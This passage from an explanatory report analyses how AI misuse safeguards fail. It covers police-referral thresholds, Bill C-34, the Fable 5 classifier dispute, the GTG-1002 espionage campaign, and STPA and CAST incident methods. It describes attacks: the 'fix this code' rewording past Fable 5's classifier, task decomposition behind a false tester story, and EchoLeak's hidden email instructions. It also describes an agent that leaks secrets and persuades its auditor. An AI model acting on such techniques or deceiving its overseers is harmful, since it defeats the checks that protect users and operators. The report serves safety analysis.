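These numbers are invented, and no reviewer can estimate such a probability to within a few percentage points. The formula is still useful because it separates two disputes. Someone who thinks OpenAI's threshold was too high may believe OpenAI underestimated the danger, or may agree about the danger but give less weight to the harm of a wrong referral. Under the formula, how soon the attack might happen matters only to the extent that a distant attack is less certain or harder to prevent.

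The benefit of a referral is particularly hard to judge in Van Rootselaar's case. The Independent reports that she had previous contacts with the police over her mental health. Because of this, they might have taken a warning from OpenAI more seriously, or treated it as one more report about someone they already knew. The Next Web acknowledges that nobody can say whether a report would have prevented the shooting.

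A company can also notify someone close to the user, which is a stronger response than closing the account but a milder one than calling the police. OpenAI introduced parental controls in late 2025 that can notify the parents of a linked teenager when the software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In April 2026 it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for the same purpose. These notices harm an innocent user much less than a police visit does, so the same reasoning supports sending them when the probability of danger is lower. They would not suit every case, since a relative may be the intended victim.

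### Who sets the threshold in Canada

In April 2026, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they found. The government has responded with Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, chatbot services would have to reduce the risk of harmful output and implement emergency measures in crisis situations. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP, according to the government's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. The commission would therefore influence the threshold for notifying police, but each company would still have to find the dangerous conversations and act on them.

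The bill is not yet law. A House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November, and further stages in the House and the Senate remained (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill in June but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*). Prime Minister Mark Carney said in late September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

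Civil liberties groups worry about the opposite error. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's argument that platforms anxious to avoid fines could suppress lawful but controversial speech. An opinion article, the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, puts the maximum penalty at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue and objects to chatbot companies standing between users and the police. The article is advocacy, but the concern about incentives is reasonable. If the law punished missed reports but not unnecessary ones, companies would have reason to refer almost everybody to the police, who would then face the same overwhelming number of false alarms that reviewers face now.

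### Raine v. OpenAI and xAI's prompt review

In the Tumbler Ridge case, a flag led to human review. The same law firm filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025 for the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide that April at age 16. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility, and replied in court that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

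If the parents are right about the flags, whether the failure was a design fault or an unused procedure depends on what OpenAI had arranged to happen after a message was flagged. If the software scored messages but nobody had connected the scores to an action, the fault lay in the design, as with a classifier that engineers leave in shadow mode, and no employee neglected a duty. If OpenAI had told its staff to read such flags and they did not, the procedure was unused. The complaint, which gives only one side's account, fits a design fault somewhat better because it describes software that never sent a case to a person who could have neglected it.

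A lapse at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes closer to the strict definition. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said in a public statement that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, bypassing the company's existing review process for prompts. On this account, xAI had a procedure that applied to the change, and nobody carried it out. No customer was misusing Grok in this case, but an unreviewed change could just as easily remove an instruction that tells a model to refuse something.

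If xAI's description is accurate, the person who changed the prompt did not simply forget the review. The access controls also had a design weakness, because they allowed that person to deploy an unreviewed prompt. xAI promised measures to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, which is sensible because software can easily check whether a second person has approved a change. Software could also check that someone at OpenAI had recorded a decision about a police referral, but not whether the decision was right.

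### Why procedures lapse

Heavy workloads are the most obvious reason procedures are not carried out. When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce hundreds of false flags for each correct one, and reviewers who have to clear them quickly will learn to dismiss them. McLeod's point about shared staff also applies. If the same few people review flags, answer appeals and search for returning users, a busy week weakens all three safeguards.

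Rarity also deprives staff of practice and feedback. Suppose that one in 1,000 borderline cases would end in violence, and that a reviewer decides 200 such cases a year. A reviewer who never refers anyone will be right 99.9 per cent of the time and can expect to work for five years before making a mistake. Even then, she may never hear about it unless the attack makes the news and someone connects it to the account, so she will learn from experience that doing nothing is safe.

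Unclear ownership can stop a procedure even when everyone involved is worried. If a dozen people look at an account, each may reasonably assume that someone more senior will act. The reported recommendations at OpenAI suggest that some reviewers spoke up, so silence was probably not the main problem there. But the plaintiffs and Kwon give different accounts of which department decides on referrals. If people inside the company were also unsure who decides, a recommendation could have gone to someone with no duty to answer it. A written rule can prevent this by naming one person who must decide by a set time and record the reasons for a refusal.

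The consequences of acting wrongly also tend to fall on different people from those of failing to act. A reviewer who calls the police about an innocent user may face a complaint within days. One who stays silent usually faces no consequences, because most flagged users never attack anyone and any victims would be strangers to the reviewer. Small practical obstacles also discourage reporting. O'Leary's promise of direct contacts with Canadian police suggests that the earlier route was slower or less certain, and the individual plaintiffs say that most of the people involved worked in California. Even an employee who is confident of the danger may hesitate to send a teenager's private messages to a police force in another country.

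More reviewers would reduce each reviewer's workload but would not change the feedback or the incentives. A company could test its procedure by sending invented cases through the live queue without telling the reviewers, just as engineers can send a known forbidden request through a product to check that the product blocks it. A test case that nobody opens points to neglect, while a wrongly dismissed one points to poor judgement or a poor rule. If a reviewer recommends a referral and nobody answers, the fault lies with the people above the reviewer. The company would need to label the test cases carefully, out of the reviewers' sight, so that no invented threat reached the police, and the tests would take reviewers' time away from real flags.

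## Hazards that were missed or drawn too narrowly

Invented test cases can reveal that a queue is going unread, but people don't write test cases for dangers they haven't thought of. Providers also choose not to guard against some dangers, and guard against others only in the form they first imagined.

### Three kinds of missed hazard

Suppose that the ambulance man has carried out his plan and investigators are reading the provider's internal documents. They might find any of these:

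- Nobody had thought of the hazard. No document mentions attacks on emergency telephone lines.
- The company knew about the hazard and accepted it. Minutes of a meeting show that staff discussed attacks on telephone lines. They decided to answer questions about load tests anyway, because many call centres run such tests and attackers can get the same advice elsewhere.
- The company had recognised the hazard in one form only. Its rules forbid flooding a website with traffic until nobody else can use it, but their authors did not consider that someone can do the same to a telephone line.

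A company that overlooked the hazard needs a better way to search for dangers. A company that considered only websites can widen its rule and add examples about telephones, which is easier because its staff already agree that the harm matters. A company that accepted the hazard may not need to change anything. Every provider accepts some hazards, since a model that refused everything an attacker might find useful would refuse most questions about chemistry and computers. But the people waiting for an ambulance had no part in that decision, and it can still be wrong, for instance if nobody asked how long a dispatch centre would take to recover.

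A classifier rule that covers only websites may be an engineering fault, or it may show that the company identified the hazard too narrowly. It is an engineering fault if the company also wanted to stop people from flooding telephone lines but gave the classifier the wrong rule. If its staff had only websites in mind, they identified the hazard too narrowly.

### Dual-use requests

Many requests are dual-use, so describing the harm more precisely does not always settle what a rule should cover. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. A safety system that judges only the text will therefore refuse some legitimate users and help some attackers, wherever designers draw the line.

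Suppose 1,000 people paste the same program into a chatbot and make the same request, to find its security flaws. 995 of them maintain the program and want to repair it, and five want to break into computers that run it. Even a perfect classifier would have to treat these identical requests alike, whereas in the earlier example of the chemistry student, a better classifier could have given the disguised weapon request the higher score. Someone at the company has to decide whether helping the 995 justifies helping the five. That depends on facts that are not in the requests, such as whether the five could find the same flaws with another tool and how quickly the 995 will repair them.

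An attacker can invent a good reason for a request, so Wybitul proposes relying on context that is harder to fake than a user's explanation. A classifier would sort each answer into a risk category, such as advanced virology, and software would check whether the user had the credentials for that category, such as a confirmed job at a research institution. The proposal is conceptual, and Wybitul acknowledges that it raises problems of privacy and unequal access.

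Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect people against. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with innocent questions, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

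On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 could now help users with laboratory results and symptoms, but not with virology, toxicology or the design of molecules. Anthropic had deliberately defined the hazard too broadly at first, and narrowed the definition once it could describe the harmless uses in more detail.

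### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's safeguards against hacking caused a much larger dispute. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of organisations that defend computer systems could use Mythos 5, through Project Glasswing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and sent the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

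Testers had found lesser jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute had developed one for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days, according to Anthropic's documentation of the model, which the Washington think tank CNAS cites in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a simpler way past the safeguards. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source programs with known flaws and wrote new programs with deliberate ones. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, in several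 steps and partly by hand.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told US officials about the report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays reporting by Politico, adds that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to do so without providing any details of the threat.

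That afternoon, the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls, which barred every foreign national from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone that night. CNAS reports that the government had never used such powers to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government over the following two weeks. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

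The 99 per cent figure comes from Anthropic and applies to one technique. As Tom's Hardware explains, the classifier detects the request and diverts it, but Fable 5 can still find the flaws. Someone who finds a wording the classifier misses may therefore get the same help.

### The arguments over the Amazon report

The government acted on a report from what it called a "highly credible trusted partner". An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as threats to national security because none surpassed the standard Mythos had set. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, and its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. If three ordinary words could get past those safeguards, officials had some reason to worry that other prompts could too.

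They also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said that the government warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the dispute would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously.

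Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It tested less capable models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and many of these models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tested on that task, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

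This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they could not have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what other people could do with the technique. The researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and a model that can solve hard problems will also solve easy ones. Someone would have to try "fix this code" on programs whose flaws the weaker models cannot find to learn whether it exposed Fable 5's unusual abilities. Anthropic maintains that it did not, but the comparison Anthropic describes covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

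Moussouris goes further and denies that the researchers bypassed anything. In her view, they were using the model to find a bug, repair it and test the repair, which programmers need to do. She argues that nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at defending computers.

A script that tests a repair may have to try to trigger the original flaw, so that the programmer can check that the repair worked. Running the same script against an unrepaired computer demonstrates an attack. This may be why Moussouris describes the output as scripts that test patches, while Anthropic describes the same output as code that demonstrates an exploit.

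Moussouris is well qualified to judge, having created Microsoft's first programme of rewards for reporting security flaws. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic chose her to review the report, and she wrote in June that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that over 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter against the controls. The letter shows how much they value such models for defence, but it adds little evidence about the technique, since Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report.

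### Anthropic's four categories and its safety margin

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a description of what its hacking classifiers are supposed to block. It divides requests about computer security into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems to test them, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
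| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, writing secure code, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, although some blocks will occur by mistake |

Prohibited uses offer attackers much more than they offer defenders. High-risk activities are part of a security professional's daily work and are legitimate when the system's owner has permitted them, but the classifier cannot detect that permission. Anthropic also lists related subjects that these classifiers do not cover, such as fraud without malware and cheating at games. Other classifiers cover some of these subjects. A list of exclusions helps an investigator distinguish what the company chose to leave out from what it never considered.

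The categories depend partly on what other models can do. A request to find a particular flaw is high-risk while only Fable 5 can find it, and the same request becomes low-risk once other widely available models can too.

Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a *safety margin*. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets one of these requests past the classifiers has bypassed a safeguard, but may still be far from getting anything harmful.

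On this basis, Anthropic distinguishes three degrees of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets an answer within the margin, a narrow harmful one gets a specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal one gets a whole class of dangerous help. Anthropic classifies all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

A margin has drawbacks even when it works. Moussouris complains in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the new classifier diverts routine coding and debugging to a weaker model, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. A company that sets a wide margin also deliberately blocks many harmless requests. People will find ways around some of these blocks, and outsiders may mistake the harmless answers they get for dangerous failures.

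### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Neither AI companies nor governments had an agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with its Glasswing partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add the scores. The last column below shows roughly how the measures apply to Amazon's technique.

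| Measure | What it assesses | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, on Anthropic's evidence |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on | Several flaws; wider use uncertain |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns the technique into a working attack | Simple wording, then several manual steps |
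| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Very easily, since the wording is public |

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however simple or well known it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for example when developers cannot fix the problem soon, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Just before that, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have given an attacker something no other tool could. Today, every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain and would rate CJS-0.

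Amazon's technique would also rate CJS-0 if Anthropic is right about the weaker models. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's side of the dispute, and Anthropic published it only days after the dispute ended. The reasoning behind the rule is still sound for a single company, because withholding help that attackers can get elsewhere does not protect anyone.

A moving baseline, which compares each new model with those already on the market, is less satisfactory for a government that oversees every company. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and jailbreaking each model helps attackers slightly more than jailbreaking the one before. Each increase is small, but the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. A regulator might also want to compare new models with those available on a fixed date.

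CNAS proposes four measures. Three resemble Anthropic's, but the fourth, *depth*, measures whether a jailbreak lasts for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, published its own draft, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft scores four very similar measures from zero to three and also gives most weight to capability gain. The Forum stresses that companies should not ignore a jailbreak that scores zero. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

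### Classifying the Fable 5 case

Anthropic knew about the hazard of narrow jailbreaks and had judged it acceptable. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company expected people to find such jailbreaks and had warned of this at launch. It planned to limit their effect and to use monitoring to catch attackers, and it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate.

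This could also be called a design fault. Fable 5 refused to review the code, then did much the same work when the researchers asked it to repair the code. If the refusal was correct, the classifier was a weak component, because it should have recognised the same task in other words. Anthropic retrained the classifier, which fits this explanation.

Alternatively, the rules may have been too narrow. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a rule against searching for flaws achieves little if users can ask for repairs instead. But the published categories allow models to repair simple flaws and to find flaws that other models can find. Anyone applying them competently would have allowed most of the Amazon researchers' requests.

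If Moussouris is right, refusing the first request was the only mistake, and the new classifier makes it more often. Her view is convincing for the flaws that Fable 5 found and repaired, but less so for the exploit code, because Anthropic itself lists exploit development among the activities it expects to block. The other models could write the same code, so releasing it probably did no harm, but the classifier seems to have allowed something it was designed to stop.

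On the public evidence, Fable 5 had a small engineering fault with little practical effect. The fault would be serious if the same technique exposed flaws that weaker models cannot find, because the classifier would then have failed to block access to Fable 5's most dangerous abilities.

Accounts differ on who was entitled to accept the risk that remained with the classifier in place. Anthropic believed it had accepted that risk properly, and a person close to the company told teiss that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. The Decoder reports that officials accused Anthropic of releasing the model before the government had set up a body that could approve it. CNAS recommends a standing process for government agencies to reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. No such process existed in June 2026, so neither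 Anthropic nor the government could have used it.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The Amazon researchers and Anthropic disagreed about the same requests, but in a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, no single request would have shown the danger. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. It detected the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations.

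The operators told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. They also divided the campaign into small technical tasks, many of which a real tester might routinely request. Claude carried out most of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. These details come from Anthropic's own investigation.

Wybitul calls this method a *decomposition attack* and attributes it to the dual-use dilemma. Providers cannot refuse every ordinary technical question, so an attacker who can divide a forbidden project into ordinary questions may get answers to all of them. This can happen even when a classifier applies its rules correctly to each question.

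By August 2025 Anthropic was already using hierarchical summarisation to look for misuse of this kind, so it had not overlooked the danger completely. Its rules for individual requests may have been too narrow because Anthropic assumed that a harmful project would contain at least one harmful request. Another possibility is that the rules covered whole projects but the monitoring was too slow to stop the first break-ins, which would be an engineering fault. Anthropic's public account does not show which explanation is right, and both may be.

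Viewing the tasks together would show that someone was breaking into computers, but not necessarily that they were committing a crime, because a hired tester might take the same steps with the owner's consent. To tell a tester from a criminal, the provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a contract with the organisation being tested. Anthropic avoids the problem in Fable 5 by trying to block this kind of testing for everyone, including legitimate testers.

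### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Engineers have methods for finding such dangers before an incident. One of them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for harm that arises from how people and machines interact, even when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who objected to the Swiss cheese model's assumption that barriers are independent, wrote a handbook on the method with John Thomas. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages. The ambulance case can illustrate them, using a flag that should reach a reviewer.

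The analysts begin with *losses*, the outcomes they want to prevent. Here the loss is that people die because they cannot reach an ambulance. The analysts then look for *hazards*, which in this method are system states that lead to a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard is that a user keeps getting help after the software has flagged him for planning an attack. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that a flagged user must not keep getting help with the plan while his case awaits a decision.

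Next, the analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what can direct what, and what information comes back:

| Controller | What it directs | Information it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Sends a flag to the queue software | None |
| Queue software | Asks a reviewer to examine the conversation | The reviewer's decision |
| Reviewer | Closes the account or lets it continue | The user's later conduct, if anyone reports it |
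| Manager | Sets staffing and instructions | Number of cases closed each week |

In the table, the manager learns how many cases the reviewers close but not how many flags they have never opened, so the weekly figures can look good while the ambulance man's case is still waiting.

In the third stage of STPA, the analysts check each instruction in the diagram for four ways it could become unsafe. Mylius applied the same four checks to a request for a person to audit an AI system's work.

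| Type of unsafe control action | The ambulance flag | Mylius's example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the instruction | The score passes the threshold, but the software sends no request to a reviewer | The software requests no audit of suspicious work |
| The instruction itself leads to a hazard | The software sends only the last message, which looks innocent, and the reviewer clears the account | The auditor reports that malicious work is trustworthy |
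| The instruction comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The request arrives after the man has his plan | The audit comes after the suspicious work has run |
| The instruction lasts too long or stops too soon | The request expires overnight, before anyone has read it | The request stays open so long that it causes a bottleneck |

Finally, the analysts work out *loss scenarios*, which explain why each unsafe action might occur. The request to the reviewer could come late because the software sends requests only once a week, because false alarms fill the queue, or because a manager who sees only the closed cases believes the reviewers are keeping up and moves two of them to other work. In STPA, the manager's belief is a flawed *process model*, a wrong picture of the system the manager controls.

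Each scenario then becomes a requirement. The company could send requests at once, show managers the age of the oldest unopened flag and test what happens when the number of flags doubles. An analyst does not need to decide in advance whether the danger comes from software or from people's conduct, which helps because the scenarios often involve both.

### What Mylius found

In 2025 Mylius reported that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but did not describe any structured method of identifying hazards in detail. He applied one such method, STPA, to a published safety plan for an AI agent that writes code and runs experiments inside an AI company. The plan is meant to stop the agent from leaking the company's secrets. It addresses misalignment, but it uses monitors and human auditors much as safeguards against misuse do.

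Mylius started with 18 hazards and worked through one, in which the agent sends secret data outside the company. He examined four of the unsafe control actions in depth. In one scenario, the security team detects a leak but delays the shutdown because managers want to finish an important project and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another, the agent persuades the human auditor that its malicious work is safe. This requires both an auditor who can be persuaded and a way for the agent to reach him, so an analyst who examined the software and the staff separately might miss it.

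He concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. He also cited a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Google estimated in its report that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

The evidence from Mylius's own study is modest. The plan he examined was a sketch its authors never meant to be complete, so finding gaps in it was fairly easy. He did not ask another team to look for hazards in the same system by ordinary discussion, and he acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He analysed only a plan on paper, and recommends that AI companies try the method on a real system and compare the results with those of their current methods.

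What STPA finds depends on where the analysts start. Mylius took his hazards from an existing threat model, so his study does not show that the method would have found a hazard missing from that model. A team at the provider in the ambulance case might do better by starting from the loss and asking how a user could stop emergency calls from getting through. If it started from the company's list of forbidden subjects, it would probably miss telephone lines again.

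The method also gives no probabilities. In the Fable 5 case, analysts could have listed both of the classifier's possible errors, helping an attacker and turning away a programmer who is repairing a hospital's software. They would still have had to decide how many programmers to turn away to stop one attacker.

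## How incident analyses assign the cause

Before an incident, analysts use STPA to list the ways a safeguard could fail. Afterwards, investigators have to decide which of those failures happened, usually from incomplete records. Industrial regulators have much more practice at this than anyone in AI. *Out of control* (2003), a guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), includes an early count of such failures in control systems, the equipment that starts, stops and regulates machinery. HSE analysed 34 incidents, including fatal crushings, gas releases and an acid spill.

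FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a news item for facilities managers, gives the stage at which each primary cause arose. The last column shows the incident counts that fit these percentages.

| Stage | Share of primary causes | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
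| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Engineers cannot specify what a control system must do until somebody has worked out which dangers it should control. If nobody realises that a press can close on a worker's hand, the specification will contain no requirement to prevent it. HSE's largest group, specification, therefore includes poor hazard analysis as well as badly written requirements. In the terms used for AI safeguards, it combines hazard identification failures with engineering faults.

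Unused procedures don't have their own group. If a mechanic skips an inspection, the incident goes under operation and maintenance, but if an engineer alters a machine and skips the required test, it goes under changes after commissioning. The percentages therefore don't show how often people skipped inspections or tests.

HSE left the incident analysis unchanged from the first edition of 1995 and said in 2003 that its findings still applied. They may still apply to machinery, but they don't justify expecting 44 per cent of AI failures to start in the specification. HSE chose cases to raise awareness of technical causes and to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so the sample wasn't meant to be representative. Even if HSE had drawn the 34 incidents at random, the true share for specification could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 61 per cent. Unlike a press, an AI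 system may also face an attacker who keeps rewording a request, and its provider can change a classifier's threshold far more often than a factory rebuilds a machine.

HSE's method is easier to transfer to AI systems than its percentages. An analyst uses a fixed list of stages, assigns each incident a primary cause and records secondary causes separately. But the choice of primary cause depends on the analyst. When HSE was planning a successor study, *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (Bowell, Cleland and Emmet, 2002) warned that an engineer and a usability expert might find different causes for the same incident, and that both could be right. Asking both would cover more causes but make the results less consistent.

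### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from accident research to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They look for three types of factor:

- *System factors* come from how developers built the agent. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the *scaffolding*, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
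- *Contextual factors* arise where people use the agent. Examples are an ambiguous task, a tool with more access than the job needs, or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in what the agent does, such as overlooking information, misinterpreting it, choosing a bad course of action or carrying out a good one badly. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

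One incident can have several kinds of cause. In 2025 security researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues identify a system factor (the scaffolding did not filter the email or the reply), a contextual factor (the attacker's message was in the inbox) and a cognitive error, though they could not determine what the error was. Copilot may have failed to tell the attacker's instructions from the user's, or it may have told them apart and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need Microsoft's activity logs and the model's written reasoning, and that reasoning might not reflect how the model reached its answer.

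These factors describe the agent and its surroundings in detail, but none is an obvious place to record that a reviewer left a flag unopened. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, an older aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues mention, handles this better. It has levels for unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision, and the organisation. For an unopened flag, an analyst could record the reviewer's omission, her fatigue, a manager who never checked the queue, and a budget that paid for too few reviewers.

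The choice of scheme can change the apparent cause. Ezell and colleagues use Grok's remarks about South Africa as an example of a problem with the system prompt, which is a system factor. xAI said that somebody had bypassed the review of prompt changes. Both descriptions can be true, but someone who read only the first might rewrite the prompt and leave the review as it was.

### Fault trees and Causal Analysis based on System Theory

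To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from the harm and works backwards through the combinations of events that could have produced it. In the ambulance case, the top of the tree might look like this:

man gets his plan = model answers AND classifier does not block AND account stays open

account stays open = no flag sent OR flag not opened OR flag dismissed

In a fault tree, the events joined by AND all had to happen, so preventing any one of them would have stopped the user. Any one of the events joined by OR would have been enough to keep the account open. An investigator can use the records to rule out branches. For example, an unopened flag in the queue rules out the branches in which the software never sent a flag or someone dismissed it.

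The tree is useful for this kind of problem because it can include both hard and soft safeguards. But it provides no basis for calling one of three necessary events *the* cause. Someone who picks the unopened flag is making a further judgement, perhaps that opening flags was the easiest step to get right or that somebody had a duty to open it. The tree also leaves out any branch the analyst did not think of.

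*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mylius has also tried fault trees on AI incidents. In a 2024 demonstration, he used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. This could quickly suggest branches of the tree, but it cannot show which branch is correct when the report contains nothing about the company's internal records.

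Leveson developed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) as a counterpart to STPA for accidents that have already happened. Investigators draw the same kind of control structure, then examine each person, team or piece of software that was supposed to keep the system safe. They establish what each of these controllers was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why its decision seemed right at the time. Then they look for problems in the structure as a whole, such as two departments that each thought the other was in charge.

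Applied to the unread flag in the ambulance case, CAST might produce these findings:

| Controller | Decision | Why it made sense at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Opened the newest flags first | The screen listed them in that order, and her target was the number of cases closed |
| Manager | Moved two reviewers to other work | The weekly report counted closed cases and left out unopened ones |
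| Executive | Turned down a request for more staff | Nobody had told her about a backlog |

A report that listed only "reviewer failed to open flag" as the cause would probably lead to a reminder or dismissal for the reviewer. These findings suggest changing the queue order, the target and the weekly report.

In *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, Dekker similarly wants investigators to consider people's decisions in the context of the events around them, instead of judging them for not doing what everyone now knows they should have done. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the same tradition of safety research to AI and warn against looking only for a broken part.

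CAST is hard to apply to AI misuse because investigators need interviews and internal documents that companies rarely give to outsiders. Investigators can also find a sympathetic explanation for almost any decision. If the manager had received three emails about the backlog and ignored them, her belief that the reviewers were keeping up would still explain her decision, but it would no longer excuse it. An investigator has to check what information was available to her as well as what she believed.

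### Studies of many incidents

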